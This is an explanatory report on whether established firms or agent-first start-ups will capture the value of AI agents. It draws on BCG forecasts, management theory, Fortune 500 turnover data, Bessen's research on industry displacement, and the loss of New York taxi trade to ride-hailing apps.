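# Will incumbents or agent-first companies capture the value of AI? The evidence from the 2010s and since

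## What the two sides predict, and how a firm captures value

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using software tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. Businesses use agents to answer customers' complaints, write software, review contracts and keep accounts. Investors and consultants disagree about which companies will profit. Some expect new companies that run on agents to take customers from established banks, law firms and service businesses, while others expect the established firms to adopt agents and keep their customers. Law firms, software vendors and outsourcing companies now face a version of the question that taxi firms, restaurants and banks faced in the 2010s, when smartphone apps and platforms (companies that match buyers with independent sellers and take a share of each sale) grew large.

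An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a new technology arrives. An agent-first company, which many writers call "AI-native", is one whose founders designed it from the start so that agents do most of the work and people direct and check it. Arnon, Rastogi and Sugana write in *The agentic company* that such start-ups treat agents as "a core operating system" rather than as a tool. Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025), in the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) article *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, describe a more extreme design, the AI-only firm, which has no human employees. They picture specialised agents in each department, a lead agent over each team and an AI chief executive at the top.

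A start-up can sell AI tools to incumbents or compete with them by selling the finished service, and these have nearly opposite consequences for incumbents. CaseFlood offers law firms agents that screen enquiries and sign up clients, so its business depends on law firms surviving. A company that used similar agents to give those clients legal advice would take revenue from the law firms. The same product can also serve some incumbents while competing with others. Sierra and Decagon sell agents that handle customer-service queries, and charge for each query the agent resolves. If an airline hires one of them to replace a call-centre contractor, that company becomes the airline's supplier and the contractor's competitor.

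Lukic and colleagues counted more than 100 start-ups founded since 2022 that report "autonomous capabilities", with average funding of $41 million. Roughly half offer a replacement for a specific job role, and more than a tenth aim to automate a whole team or department. A replacement for a role needs an employer to buy it, so the count is probably better evidence that more start-ups are selling to incumbents than that more are competing with them.

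### The case for entrants

In the BCG article, Lukic and colleagues imagine an insurer that launches with no underwriters or claims adjusters, charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes. They give three reasons to take the scenario seriously. The first is cost. An AI-only firm would pay for computing instead of wages, and by their figures the price of using AI models falls about tenfold a year while wages tend to rise. They put the coding agent Devin at $9 an hour, against $30 to $75 for a human programmer, though an hour of each may not yield the same amount of finished work. The second is service, since agents work around the clock and some insurers that rely heavily on AI report cutting claims processing times more than fifty-fold. The third is that a firm made of software could copy or delete agents as demand changes and revise its strategy weekly instead of yearly.

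In October 2025 the same authors wrote that no true AI-only firm existed, and that they did not know whether one would arrive in five years or 15. That still appears to hold at the end of 2026, though some companies have come closer. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought three small online businesses and handed their daily running to a network of agents called Steve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that one business had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, that another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and that the third was too new to assess. According to Skyfall AI's announcement, the trial had run for a little over two months at two of the businesses and one week at the third. The revenue figures come from the company and do not show profits.

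Skyfall's businesses also still have a human boss. An owner sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. Every action the agents propose goes through a rule engine, which lets it run automatically, lets it run with a notice to the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might let the agents refund up to $30 and hold anything larger for approval. The agents also had trouble coordinating, which BCG had listed among the unsolved problems. During a website update, two agents kept passing a task back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to finish it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

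Company law may also change to accommodate AI-run firms. Lukic and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction recognised an AI as a legal person, so humans would have to found AI-only firms and sign for them. In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill to create a corporate category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In July Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026) described a Delaware proposal to give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial scheme. Both were proposals, and a company can be agent-first without either.

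A less dramatic but probably more useful prediction comes from BCG's 2026 article on who will keep the gains from AI. BCG expects the most dangerous entrants to sell the most profitable slice of an incumbent's business separately and leave the incumbent with the rest. It attributes their advantage to organisation rather than technology. A new company has no inherited staff, offices or procedures, so its costs in knowledge work start far below an incumbent's, and it can profitably serve groups of customers too small for the incumbent. Retail advertising is an older example of the profitable slice going to another company. A platform such as Amazon controls what shoppers see and earns margins of 70% to 90% on advertising, while the retailer that ships the product earns a low single-digit margin.

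Vivian Lee, Linda Mantia and Jon McNeill made a similar case in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. SUCCESS's *Agentic AI Startups Are Rewriting the Rules of Competition* (2026) reports their claim that a handful of people can now build in weeks what once took a large team more than a year. A newsletter summary of their article, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How to Compete Against Agentic Startups*, lists five advantages for start-ups with agents. They can change a product quickly after customers complain, find customers with automated marketing, run business functions with fewer people, launch with much less capital, and use what they learn from each customer to improve the next version. The fifth advantage matters most, because an incumbent can copy a product more easily than it can catch up with a rival whose lead grows with every job. It is also the hardest to find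 evidence for, because that requires following the same companies for years.

Start-ups have not always captured much of the value of AI. In *AI*, a blog post written before the release of GPT-4, Elad Gil estimated how start-ups and incumbents had split the value of earlier technologies. He guessed that start-ups took 60% or 70% of the value of the first internet wave, 20% for mobile and nearly all for cryptocurrency. In the AI wave of the 2010s, which brought image recognition and better recommendations, he thought nearly all the value had gone to incumbents such as Google, Facebook and Netflix. These rough guesses depend on his definitions. For example, he counts Apple as an incumbent in mobile because it already existed, although it displaced Nokia.

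Gil offered several explanations for the start-ups' poor showing. An entrant usually needs a product about ten times better to overcome an incumbent's customers, capital and distribution, and the AI of that period made products perhaps half to three times better. Incumbents also had the large data sets that training then required. And many start-ups chose markets where product quality did not determine sales. In the 1970s, for example, a Stanford program called Mycin identified infections better than the university's own infectious-disease staff, but hospitals never adopted it. Gil expected start-ups to do better this time, because general-purpose language models were stronger and reduced the need for private data, but he did not expect them to win outright. Incumbents had grown so large that a 10% rise in Google's market value would have equalled about 130 times the value of Stability AI,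 then one of the best-known AI start-ups.

### The case for incumbents

Model developers, the companies that train general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), sell access to incumbents and start-ups alike, and BCG expects competitors to reach parity in the underlying technology within two to three years. If so, AI by itself will give no firm a lasting lead, and success will depend on a firm's other assets. Incumbents already have customers, licences, brands, sales forces and years of records. A start-up has to acquire each of these while the incumbent learns to use the model.

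AI may make some of these possessions more valuable. Visa's network processes more than 257 billion transactions a year, according to the same article, and each one helps train the models that catch fraud. An entrant with an equally good model lacks those transactions. Something similar holds for a system of record, the software in which a business keeps its official data on customers, contracts or accounts. *The incumbents are coming*, from the venture capital firm a16z, sets out the argument that as agents do more work through such systems, the data and permissions inside them become more valuable, and the owner can charge for access or offer its own agent. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, already has an agent that reviews contracts.

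Gil points out that an incumbent can win with a product half as good as a rival's if it bundles it with one that customers already have, and cites Microsoft's Teams against Slack. Trust also favors incumbents. BCG, which warned of AI-only insurers, concedes that a new one might struggle to convince people that it would pay their claims, and suggests that incumbents could guarantee its promises for a share of the revenue. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, Lee, Mantia and McNeill also think start-ups face more risk around quality, reliability and compliance, and a shortage of people for the human roles that remain.

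This case is much stronger for some incumbents than for others. BCG expects mid-sized firms to suffer most, since they carry the costs of an old organisation without the data or network of a very large one. It also expects physical assets, trusted relationships and data that a business generates continuously to last better as advantages than expertise, old stores of data and efficient operations, which AI makes cheaper to imitate. This is a consultancy's judgement, but if it is right, a professional firm that relies mainly on its expertise has less protection than a payments network.

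Nearly everyone who publishes a forecast on this question has a financial interest in the answer. BCG sells advice to the executives it warns. McNeill runs a venture studio, a company that founds start-ups and holds shares in them, and Mantia sits on the boards of both agent-first and established companies. Gil discloses having invested in AI companies for more than ten years. The a16z article sets out the incumbents' case in order to answer it, then explains where start-ups can still win. Arnon and his co-authors work for the venture arm of Citi, a bank that would itself be displaced if the boldest forecasts came true. On the other side, incumbents' managers want shareholders to believe that customers will stay. Model developers earn money from both sides. These interests don't cancel out, because consultants and venture investors both gain when executives feel urgency, while few people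 are paid to predict that little will change.

### Why an established firm might fail to adapt

If incumbents can buy the same technology, anyone who predicts their defeat has to explain why they would fail to use it. Economists and management scholars proposed several explanations well before AI agents existed.

The best known theory is that of Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. He used "disruption" for one particular way that entrants displace leading firms, though people commonly use it for any such displacement. As the World Economic Forum's *What is disruptive innovation?* (2016) summarises it, a small company enters where the incumbent is not paying attention, either at the cheap end of the market or among people who were not buying at all. Its product is worse at first, so the incumbent's customers stay despite the lower price, but it improves until they switch.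 Christensen used "sustaining innovation" for making a better product for a firm's existing customers, even through a major breakthrough, and he expected incumbents to be good at it.

In this theory, the incumbent's mistake comes from sensible management. Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption* explains that proposals for cheap products with thin margins compete for money inside the firm with proposals to serve better-paying customers, and generally lose. By the time the entrant competes for the incumbent's best customers, it has had years to improve. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Is Uber disruptive?*, reduces the theory to two tests. The entrant's product must begin worse on qualities that the incumbent's customers care about, and it must improve fast enough to compete for them later. The outcome then depends on whether the incumbent can react. Christensen said Uber was not disruptive because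 it had started neither at the neglected low end of the market nor by creating a market of new customers (Fortune, 2015).

By these tests, most current forecasts are not about disruption in Christensen's sense. BCG's imaginary insurer is cheaper and faster from its first day, so it fails the first test. The entrants in BCG's later article start with the most profitable part of the market rather than the cheap end, so incumbents have strong reason to fight for it. A service that drafts simple wills for people who would never have hired a lawyer, and later moves up to company law, would fit the theory much better.

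A firm can also see the threat, spend money on it and still fail. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studied makers of photolithographic alignment equipment, which semiconductor factories use to position circuit patterns on a wafer. The paper distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together. Over time, a firm builds the second kind into its departments, its habits of communication and the questions its engineers think to ask. An innovation that keeps familiar components but links them differently makes that knowledge useless. Because the knowledge sits in routines that nobody examines, the firm finds the problem hard to recognise and correct.

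An AI agent in an office may well be a change of this type. Reading a claim, checking a policy and writing a letter are all familiar steps, but the agent changes who does them, in what order, and where a person needs to look. An insurer that gives each department its own AI assistant saves a few minutes at each desk but keeps the old handovers and queues. According to SUCCESS, the research firm Forrester similarly says that agents added to workflows built around human speed save time on tasks without changing the value of the whole. Choudary (2026), in *Why New Technologies Don’t Transform Incumbents*, likewise argues that older companies tend to change one thing at a time while challengers rethink how the work gets done. Incumbents can redesign their work, but Henderson and Clark's argument implies that they will face delays and waste effort. Whether they survive this depends on how long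 the entrant needs to find customers.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason why an incumbent might not want to develop a new method. Suppose a firm with no competitors earns 20 on each job, and a new method would let whoever owns it earn 50. An entrant that develops the method gains 50, but the incumbent gains only 30 because it gives up the 20 it already earns. If developing the method costs the equivalent of 40 a job, it is worthwhile for the entrant but not for the incumbent. A law firm that bills by the hour is in roughly this position when it considers software that would reduce its billable hours. However, Arrow's comparison assumes that the incumbent keeps its 20 if it does nothing. Once an entrant is sure to introduce the method and take the market, the incumbent is choosing between 50 and nothing, so it should no longer be reluctant. The argument is therefore much better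 at explaining why incumbents move slowly before a credible rival appears than why they move slowly afterwards.

### Who keeps the saving

Value capture is the share of a technology's gains that a given party keeps, as profit, pay or lower prices. In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions while other firms do. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) restates his answer, which is that profit depends on complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to profit from an invention, such as customers, licences, brand, data and distribution. When rivals can easily copy an invention, the profit goes to whoever controls the scarce complementary assets. A firm gains no such advantage from assets that anyone can buy. Assets matter most when they and the invention depend on each other.

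Hydari and Muzaffar think that many uses of AI are easy to copy, since general models can approximate sorting, summarising, drafting and first-pass reasoning. They add a kind of asset that Teece did not single out, accountability assets: the evidence, review, sign-off and assignable responsibility that let someone defend a decision afterwards. Their prediction depends on how hard an output is to check and whether responsibility for it can pass to another firm. Any supplier can do work that is easy to check and whose responsibility is easy to transfer, such as pulling data out of documents. But a client who needs an audit opinion needs a firm that will take responsibility for it. Their paper is theoretical and illustrates its claims without testing them, but it offers a reason why an auditor might keep its fee after software has taken over most of the auditing.

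Teece's argument favours whoever holds the scarce asset, which need not be an incumbent. An entrant can obtain a licence, hire a professional authorised to sign, or buy a business. Skyfall bought businesses that already had products and put its agents to work on them.

An example shows how much these conditions matter. An incumbent sells a service for 120 that costs it 100 to supply, and AI cuts that cost to 40.

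If only an entrant has the AI, it charges just under 100, the lowest price at which the incumbent can survive, and earns almost 60. If everyone has the AI and customers see no difference between firms, they undercut each other until the price reaches 40. If everyone has it but customers will pay 30 more for an incumbent they trust, the incumbent charges just under 70, because entrants can go no lower than 40. If everyone has it and customers have no such preference, but the AI supplier can charge 25 a job on top of the 40, everyone's cost rises to 65 and the price settles there too.

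| Situation | Price | Entrant earns | Incumbent earns | AI supplier earns | Customer saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 120 | – | 20 | – | – |
| Only an entrant has AI | just under 100 | almost 60 | 0 | 0 | just over 20 |
| Everyone has AI, no preference | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Everyone has AI, incumbent worth 30 more | just under 70 | 0 | almost 30 | 0 | just over 50 |
| Everyone has AI, supplier charges 25 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 55 |

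Each row after the first assumes the same technology and divides the same 80, which is the 60 that AI saves plus the 20 that the incumbent used to earn. BCG reasons similarly in its forecasts for whole sectors. It expects retailers to pass almost all of the gain to shoppers within a few years because competition is fierce. In finance, it expects shareholders to keep most of the gain for now because of regulation and the small number of large firms. It also expects the suppliers of computing and AI to take a share in nearly every sector, though investors and software companies dispute how much model developers can keep.

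"Having the AI" in this example means having cut the cost to 40, which takes more than buying a model. If, as Henderson and Clark's argument suggests, an incumbent buys the model but keeps its old procedures, it might cut its cost only to 70. A lone entrant would then have to charge just under 70 and would earn almost 30, half as much as before, with the difference going to customers. Slow adaptation by incumbents therefore protects the entrant's profit, which shrinks as they catch up, even if they never win back a customer. The incumbent's premium also lasts only while each customer prefers one particular incumbent. If several equally trusted incumbents compete for the same customer, they cut their prices until the premium of 30 is gone.

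Survival, growth and value capture are thus separate outcomes, and a company can have any one without the others. In the row where everyone has AI and customers have no preference, an entrant could win half the market and grow for years without making a profit. If customers bought three times as many jobs at 40 as they did at 120, the industry would do three times the work for the same revenue and no profit. An incumbent that customers value at 30 more, but which has cut its cost only to 65, can still charge just under 70 and keep every customer, but its profit falls from 20 a job to almost 5. BCG calls this pattern, in which sales, market share and customer loyalty look healthy while the margin shrinks, hollowing. A count of surviving firms, such as the one Julian Birkinshaw made for 1995 to 2020, would still include that incumbent.

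## How many leading firms were displaced from 1995 to 2020

Roughly half of the companies in the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's annual list of the largest American companies by revenue, have left the list since the 1990s. Business writers often claim that digital technology destroyed these companies, but few of them went bankrupt, and their replacements were mostly not start-ups.

### What became of the 1995 list

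*How Incumbents Survive and Thrive* (Birkinshaw, 2022) compares the lists of 1995 and 2020. Of the 500 companies on the 1995 list, 198 were still there in 2020. Another 256 had merged, changed owners or become too small to qualify, and only 35 (7%) had gone bankrupt. The remaining 11 are unexplained. In total, about 60% of the companies left the list over the 25 years. That is equivalent to a steady rate of 3.6% a year, at which half the companies on a list would leave in 19 years.

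Birkinshaw found that 231 of the 302 companies that joined, or about three in four, already existed in 1995 and had grown enough to qualify. Another 54 were spin-offs or reorganisations of older businesses. Only 17 began after 1995, among them Google, Facebook, Netflix, Tesla and Uber.

His comparison for the Global 500, *Fortune*'s worldwide list, gave a similar result. 164 companies stayed on the list, and 12 of the 2020 members were entirely new. The list also gained 116 companies from China and lost 95 from Japan, so China's growth probably changed it more than internet start-ups did.

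The popular claim also lacks a baseline. Fortune (2024) reported that 49 companies from the first list, published in 1955, were still in the Fortune 500. That is a loss of 3.3% a year over 69 years, most of them before online shopping existed. The lists are not fully comparable, because the first covered only industrial companies. *Fortune* added service companies in 1995 (Murray, 2015, *5 things you didn't know about the Fortune 500*), so a steelmaker could lose its place that year merely because banks and retailers had become eligible. Even so, the loss of 3.6% a year since 1995 does not look like a sharp increase.

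Some of the gloomiest forecasts use a different list, the S&P 500, which depends on companies' stock-market value. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education repeats a 2016 estimate by the consultancy Innosight that companies stayed in the index for an average of 33 years in 1965 and 20 years in 1990, and would stay only 14 by 2026. At that rate, about half would leave within ten years. But a company can leave the index without losing sales, because another firm buys it or investors come to value other companies more.

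### Why the counts of new companies differ

*The Economist* counted 52 Fortune 500 companies created after 1990, three times Birkinshaw's figure, according to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of its 2023 article. Birkinshaw's earlier count, in London Business School's *The truth about disruption for big business*, gave either 63 or 14. Most of the gap comes from spin-offs.

| Count | Founded | Spin-offs and restructurings | New companies |
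|---|---|---|---|
| Birkinshaw, earlier | 1994 or later | included | 63 |
| Birkinshaw, earlier | 1994 or later | excluded | 14 |
| Birkinshaw, 2020 list | after 1995 | included | 71 |
| Birkinshaw, 2020 list | after 1995 | excluded | 17 |
| *The Economist*, 2023 | after 1990 | probably some included | 52 |

The 63 include Mondelez and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which are new as legal entities but inherited their products and customers from much older companies. In energy, 14 of 61 companies counted as new, and all 14 came out of restructurings. The narrower counts are the right ones for judging whether start-ups displaced incumbents. *The Economist* used the earliest starting date and still found fewer than 63 companies, so it probably left out some spin-offs. It can hardly have left out all of them, because about 35 genuine start-ups would then have had to come mainly from the first half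 of the 1990s.

The starting date changes the numbers less, but it affects how Amazon is counted. Amazon began in 1994, so it is among the 14 in Birkinshaw's earlier count but cannot be among the 17 that began after 1995. It is presumably one of the 231 that "already existed", a group that includes firms a century old. Adding Amazon to the 17 would make the total 18, still under 4% of the list.

Newcomers were also concentrated in a few sectors. In the earlier count, with spin-offs included, 11 of 42 technology companies, 4 of 12 media companies and 8 of 46 retailers dated from 1994 or later. Five sectors had no newcomers, and ten had one or two. Household products, with Procter & Gamble and Colgate-Palmolive still among the leaders, would have looked much the same in the 1970s. A summary of *How incumbents survive and thrive* (Birkinshaw, 2022) likewise describes financial services, health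 care and manufacturing as stable.

New technology has sometimes had a larger effect than this. SUFE's *A Special Generation of US Companies Remains on Top* describes research on the industrial companies in *Fortune*'s 2018 list, a large share of which were founded between about 1880 and 1920. These older companies started when large-scale machinery had just become much cheaper to adopt, learned to use it early, and kept their lead for a century. By 2020 the internet had produced no comparable group of companies outside technology, media and retail, though 25 years is a short time to become one of the country's 500 largest companies.

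### How often market leaders lose their place

*Declining Industrial Disruption*, by Bessen, Denk and colleagues, measures displacement within industries, because a company can fall from first to tenth in its own industry and still be among the 500 largest in the country. It ranks the firms in each industry by sales and defines the displacement rate as the share of the top four that have dropped out of that group four years later. According to Michel's summary of the working paper, it also counts how often a lower-ranked firm jumped into the top four, and the two measures moved together.

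Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) report in *Declining Industrial Dynamism* that the displacement rate rose for several decades from 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000. Bessen writes in *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition* that it fell "from over 20 percent to around 10 percent". If the risk is the same every year, a four-year rate of 20% means that 43% of leaders lose their place within ten years, and a rate of 10% means that 23% do. Leaders therefore became safer in the years when managers worried most about disruption.

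Bessen's *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* puts a top-four bank's chance of losing its place within four years at 14.9% in the 1990s and 10.1% in the 2010s. At a constant annual rate, the 1990s figure is about 4.0% a year (1 minus the fourth root of 0.851), or 33% over ten years. The 2010s figure is 2.6% a year, or 23% over ten years. Among four leading banks, the expected number of lost places per decade fell from about 1.3 to 0.9. Banking was already more stable than the average industry, and its rate fell by a third, compared with a half for the average.

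The displacement rate counts every leading firm that lost its place, whether or not a start-up took it. The rate rises if the fifth-largest bank overtakes the fourth, or if two smaller banks merge and pass it, just as it does if a financial technology start-up passes it. The rate is therefore an upper limit on how often start-ups displaced industry leaders, and they probably did so much less often.

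Bennett, a management scholar at Duke University, also concluded in 2020 that large firms had become more entrenched. He measured how likely a top-ranked firm was to remain in the top ranks the next year, and found that this likelihood had risen steadily since the 1970s, with no period of rising turnover before 2000. Among smaller firms, turnover increased. The two studies agree about the years since 2000, and their different rankings and time spans may explain why they disagree about the earlier decades. Bennett's result for smaller firms suggests that a new company's biggest threat may be other new companies.

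### Why leaders became safer after 2000

Bessen and his co-authors attribute most of the decline to software that large firms develop for their own use. American firms outside the software business spent $19 billion on such software in 1985 and now spend about $240 billion a year. Bessen (2021) reports in *Unlocking Frontier Technology* that this spending includes custom software from outside contractors, and that by 2019 it nearly equaled investment in industrial equipment other than computers. The top four firms in each industry have increased their spending on such software eightfold since 2000, far more than the firms just below them.

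The software helps because it lets a firm handle more variety. Walmart's systems manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust each store's stock to local demand. This helped Walmart overtake Sears and Kmart in the 1990s, and the same kind of investment then protected its lead. A rival might copy part of such a system, but Bessen argues that the combination of software, data, equipment and reorganised work is very hard to imitate.

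His example of a start-up that ran into this problem was Nuance Communications, an AI company. It developed speech recognition that could handle a large vocabulary, and Apple built the first version of Siri on it. Nuance's sales grew by an average of 27% a year for almost a decade and reached $1.7 billion in 2013. Then its customers became its competitors. Amazon put more than 10,000 engineers on its Alexa assistant, over ten times Nuance's core research staff at its peak. Amazon and Google could also improve their products with data from vast numbers of users. Nuance stopped growing, retreated to niches such as health care, and sold itself to Microsoft in 2021. Its investors did not do badly, but the incumbents kept the market.

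Matching dates alone do not show that software caused the decline, so the researchers first looked for anything that had changed for leading firms, relative to the second tier, at about the time displacement fell. The gap in software spending had grown enormously, but gaps in acquisitions, lobbying and economies of scale had not changed. The top four's acquisitions peaked in the mid-1990s, for example, so leaders were not protecting themselves by buying more rivals. The researchers then used a firm-level statistical model that separates software from other investments. In that model, leaders that invested more in software and other intangible assets were less likely to lose their place, and these investments accounted for most of the decline.

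Causation could still run the other way, since a firm with a secure position can afford to spend more on software. To address this, Bessen's *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much firms spend on software and affects the outcome only through that spending. The paper finds that proprietary systems accounted for much of the growth in leading firms' market shares. This is good evidence, but it concerns market shares rather than displacement, and nobody can fully verify that the instrument affects the outcome only through software spending. Bessen calls the link "plausibly causal", which seems about right.

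Several other explanations also fit the dates. Minneapolis Fed's *When the Disrupters Lose Their Drive* describes work by the economist Jane Olmstead-Rumsey, who thinks smaller firms became less able to overtake leaders because the quality of their patents fell steeply after 2000. Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) emphasises knowledge no longer spreading from leaders to followers. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research, cites Peters and Walsh's finding that slower population growth reduced both the founding of firms and creative destruction, in which new firms and methods replace old ones. Bessen's data fit this demographic explanation less well, because technology start-ups kept appearing at a healthy rate but grew more slowly. After 2000, firms grew only half as fast as equally productive firms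 had in the 1980s and 1990s.

Critics dispute the growth in dominance more than the decline in turnover. ITIF, a Washington think tank, calculates in *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) that the top four firms' average combined market share in narrowly defined industries rose only from 34.3% to 35.3% between 2002 and 2017. It adds that leaders may keep their places because they are more productive. Bessen would largely agree, since in his account leaders win by serving customers better. The market share figures are also compatible with his findings, because the top four's share can stay at 35% whether or not they are the same four firms each year.

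If Bessen is right about the cause, it is unclear whether AI agents will make leading firms easier or harder to displace. Leaders gained from systems that were expensive to build and that nobody else could buy. Model developers sell their models to anyone, much as Amazon opened its internal computing systems to the public as a cloud service. Bessen credits that move with helping productive young firms grow. Agents that write software should also make custom systems cheaper for small firms. But code is only one part of the combination Bessen describes, and a start-up would still lack Walmart's data and suppliers.

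### What a count of survivors misses

Birkinshaw concedes that some firms he counts as survivors may have been hollowed out in the way BCG describes. Hilton and InterContinental survived, but Airbnb took growth they might have had, and the travel sites Booking and Expedia reduced their margins. He thinks online selling similarly hurt consumer goods makers such as Unilever.

Mergers also make the totals hard to interpret. The 256 companies that left the list without going bankrupt include some that buyers wanted badly, some that sold because they were failing, and some that shrank. Depending on how many sold because they were failing or shrank, anywhere from 7% to 58% of the companies on the 1995 list could have suffered a serious defeat. The totals don't show how much of that was due to digital technology.

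A list of 500 also gives every company one place, whatever its size, and ranks companies by sales. Birkinshaw accepts that a ranking by stock-market value would include many more young digital firms, but replies that share prices mainly reflect investors' belief in future disruption. That is a fair answer for companies that lose money, but a weaker one for the most successful companies. By *The Economist*'s figures, as Wladawsky-Berger reports them, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined $200 billion on research and development in one year, equal to 80% of their combined profits. That implies profits of about $250 billion, and three of the five companies began in 1994 or later. Although the internet put few new companies on the list, some of them captured a great deal of value.

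Displacement rates have a different limitation, because they measure competition within an industry and can miss competition from outside it. If the four largest newspaper companies each lose half of their revenue to online advertising, and smaller newspapers suffer equally, the same four remain the largest and the displacement rate is zero. Bessen and his co-authors acknowledge that new technologies still disrupt whole industries and give newspapers as an example. Some forecasters expect AI to hurt professional services through this kind of outside competition.

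Some stock market evidence is also more favourable to small firms. Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips identified times over 70 years when a burst of new technology spread across several industries at once. Small firms then invested more, grew faster and made more lasting gains in value than large ones. These small firms were not necessarily new, and they could rise in value without displacing a leader. But if AI agents bring a similar burst, the averages for ordinary years may be a poor guide.

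### Measuring the pressure on firms that survive

A newer approach measures how much rivals' inventions threaten each firm, whether or not the firm survives. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (2026) does this for American listed companies from 1997 to 2019. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues used language models to summarise the technology in each firm's patents and annual reports, separating what the firm sells from what it uses in its own operations. They converted the summaries into lists of numbers to score how closely each firm's technology resembled every other firm's recent inventions. They gave more weight to inventions that were valuable relative to the inventor's size. A firm's exposure is high when other companies have made valuable inventions close to what it does.

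More exposed firms did worse. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between firms, was followed by a decline in profit growth of about 11% over one year and 29% over five. Revenue, market share and employment also fell. Average productivity did not rise noticeably faster in more exposed industries, but the gap between their fastest- and slowest-growing firms widened. In this sample, creative destruction mostly moved business from some firms to others. These results are correlations, but they support the objection that counting surviving firms can miss large losses.

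Firms under similar pressure also had different outcomes. Kodak was around the 81st percentile for exposure among consumer-goods companies in the late 1990s and in the high 80s in the four years before its bankruptcy in 2012. Procter & Gamble was between about the 81st and 90th percentiles throughout the period but remained a leader in household products. Broad industry categories explain only about 1.5% of the variation in exposure, so a firm's sector is a poor guide to how threatened that firm is.

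Average exposure peaked around 2000, declined into the early 2010s and then partly recovered. The decline may be another reason why leaders lost their places less often after 2000, because they faced less pressure from other firms' inventions for about a decade. It cannot be the whole explanation, since leaders were still safe when exposure rose again.

The measure works best for patented technology and misses much of what platforms did. Retail has one of the lowest average exposures of any sector, although Birkinshaw found it among the three with the most turnover. Kakhbod and colleagues note that it cannot capture inventions by private companies or unpatented changes in business models. Uber's way of matching drivers with passengers was largely a new business model, and Uber stayed private until 2019. Most of the taxi firms and drivers that lost fares to Uber were too small to appear in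 the Fortune 500 or to file the annual reports the measure depends on.

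## Ride-hailing and the taxi trade

Few established businesses lost as much to the platforms of the 2010s as taxi owners did. In New York City, a permit to run one yellow taxi cost about $1 million in 2013 and costs about $100,000 now. Uber and Lyft run ride-hailing services, in which a phone app matches passengers with drivers who supply their own cars. In New York they provide about five trips for every taxi trip.

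New York has the best records because its Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses both taxis and app-based cars and publishes trip counts for each. But the city is not typical, because Manhattan's density made its taxis better able to compete with Uber than taxis almost anywhere else in America.

### What a medallion protected

New York's taxi permit is the medallion, a metal plate on the hood that an owner can sell or borrow against. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2014 Taxicab Fact Book* (2014), the city introduced medallions in 1937 with a limit of 16,900, cut the number to 11,787 after the Second World War, and did not raise it until 1996. By 2014 there were only 13,437. Because the commission also set fares, owners could not charge more when taxis were scarce, so the scarcity pushed up the price of medallions. The average price was $2,500 when trading began after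 the war. In 2013 it was about $967,000 for a medallion whose owner could hold only one, and $1.15 million for the kind fleets bought.

The medallion gave its owner less protection from competition than one would expect from its price. Until 2013 only yellow taxis could pick up passengers who hailed them in the street, but the city issued unlimited numbers of a separate licence for cars booked in advance. Around 25,000 neighbourhood car-service vehicles and 10,000 "black cars", which mostly served companies, operated under these licences. Passengers usually had to phone a dispatcher to book one, which was a poor substitute for hailing a taxi in Manhattan.

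Uber and Lyft put their drivers in the unlimited category. Legally, a passenger who tapped a phone and waited four minutes had booked in advance, but the experience was much like hailing a taxi. The city never repealed the taxi owners' monopoly on street hails, but the monopoly became worth much less once people had another quick way to get a car.

### What taxi owners lost

In the five years to late 2013, New York's yellow taxis made about 485,000 trips a day. The table shows average daily trips after that, from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* (2018). The city created green taxis for areas outside central Manhattan, and the large apps were Uber, Lyft, Juno and Via.

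| Average daily trips | 2016 | 2017 | First half of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow taxis | 359,265 | 310,950 | 296,295 |
| Green taxis | 44,892 | 32,166 | 26,029 |
| Other booked cars | 108,092 | 91,462 | 80,259 |
| Large apps | 253,864 | 435,337 | 600,601 |
| Total | 766,113 | 869,915 | 1,003,184 |

The apps added about 347,000 trips a day over this period, while everyone else lost about 110,000. So roughly two-thirds of the apps' growth probably came from trips that people had previously made another way, such as by subway, or had not made at all. In the year to January 2016, however, yellow taxis lost 60,000 trips a day and Uber gained 70,000, according to Schneider's tabulation of the commission's data. Uber seems to have grown mainly at the expense of taxis at first, and later mainly by enlarging the market.

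The pandemic then cut taxi trips further. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024* counts 41.2 million taxi trips in 2024. In *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines*, Hines (2026) told the city council that taxi trips rose 16% in 2025 but were still only 57% of their 2019 level. These figures imply about 131,000 taxi trips a day in 2025, roughly a quarter of the number before Uber became large. Uber and Lyft, the only two large apps left, made over 243 million trips that year, or about 666,000 a day.

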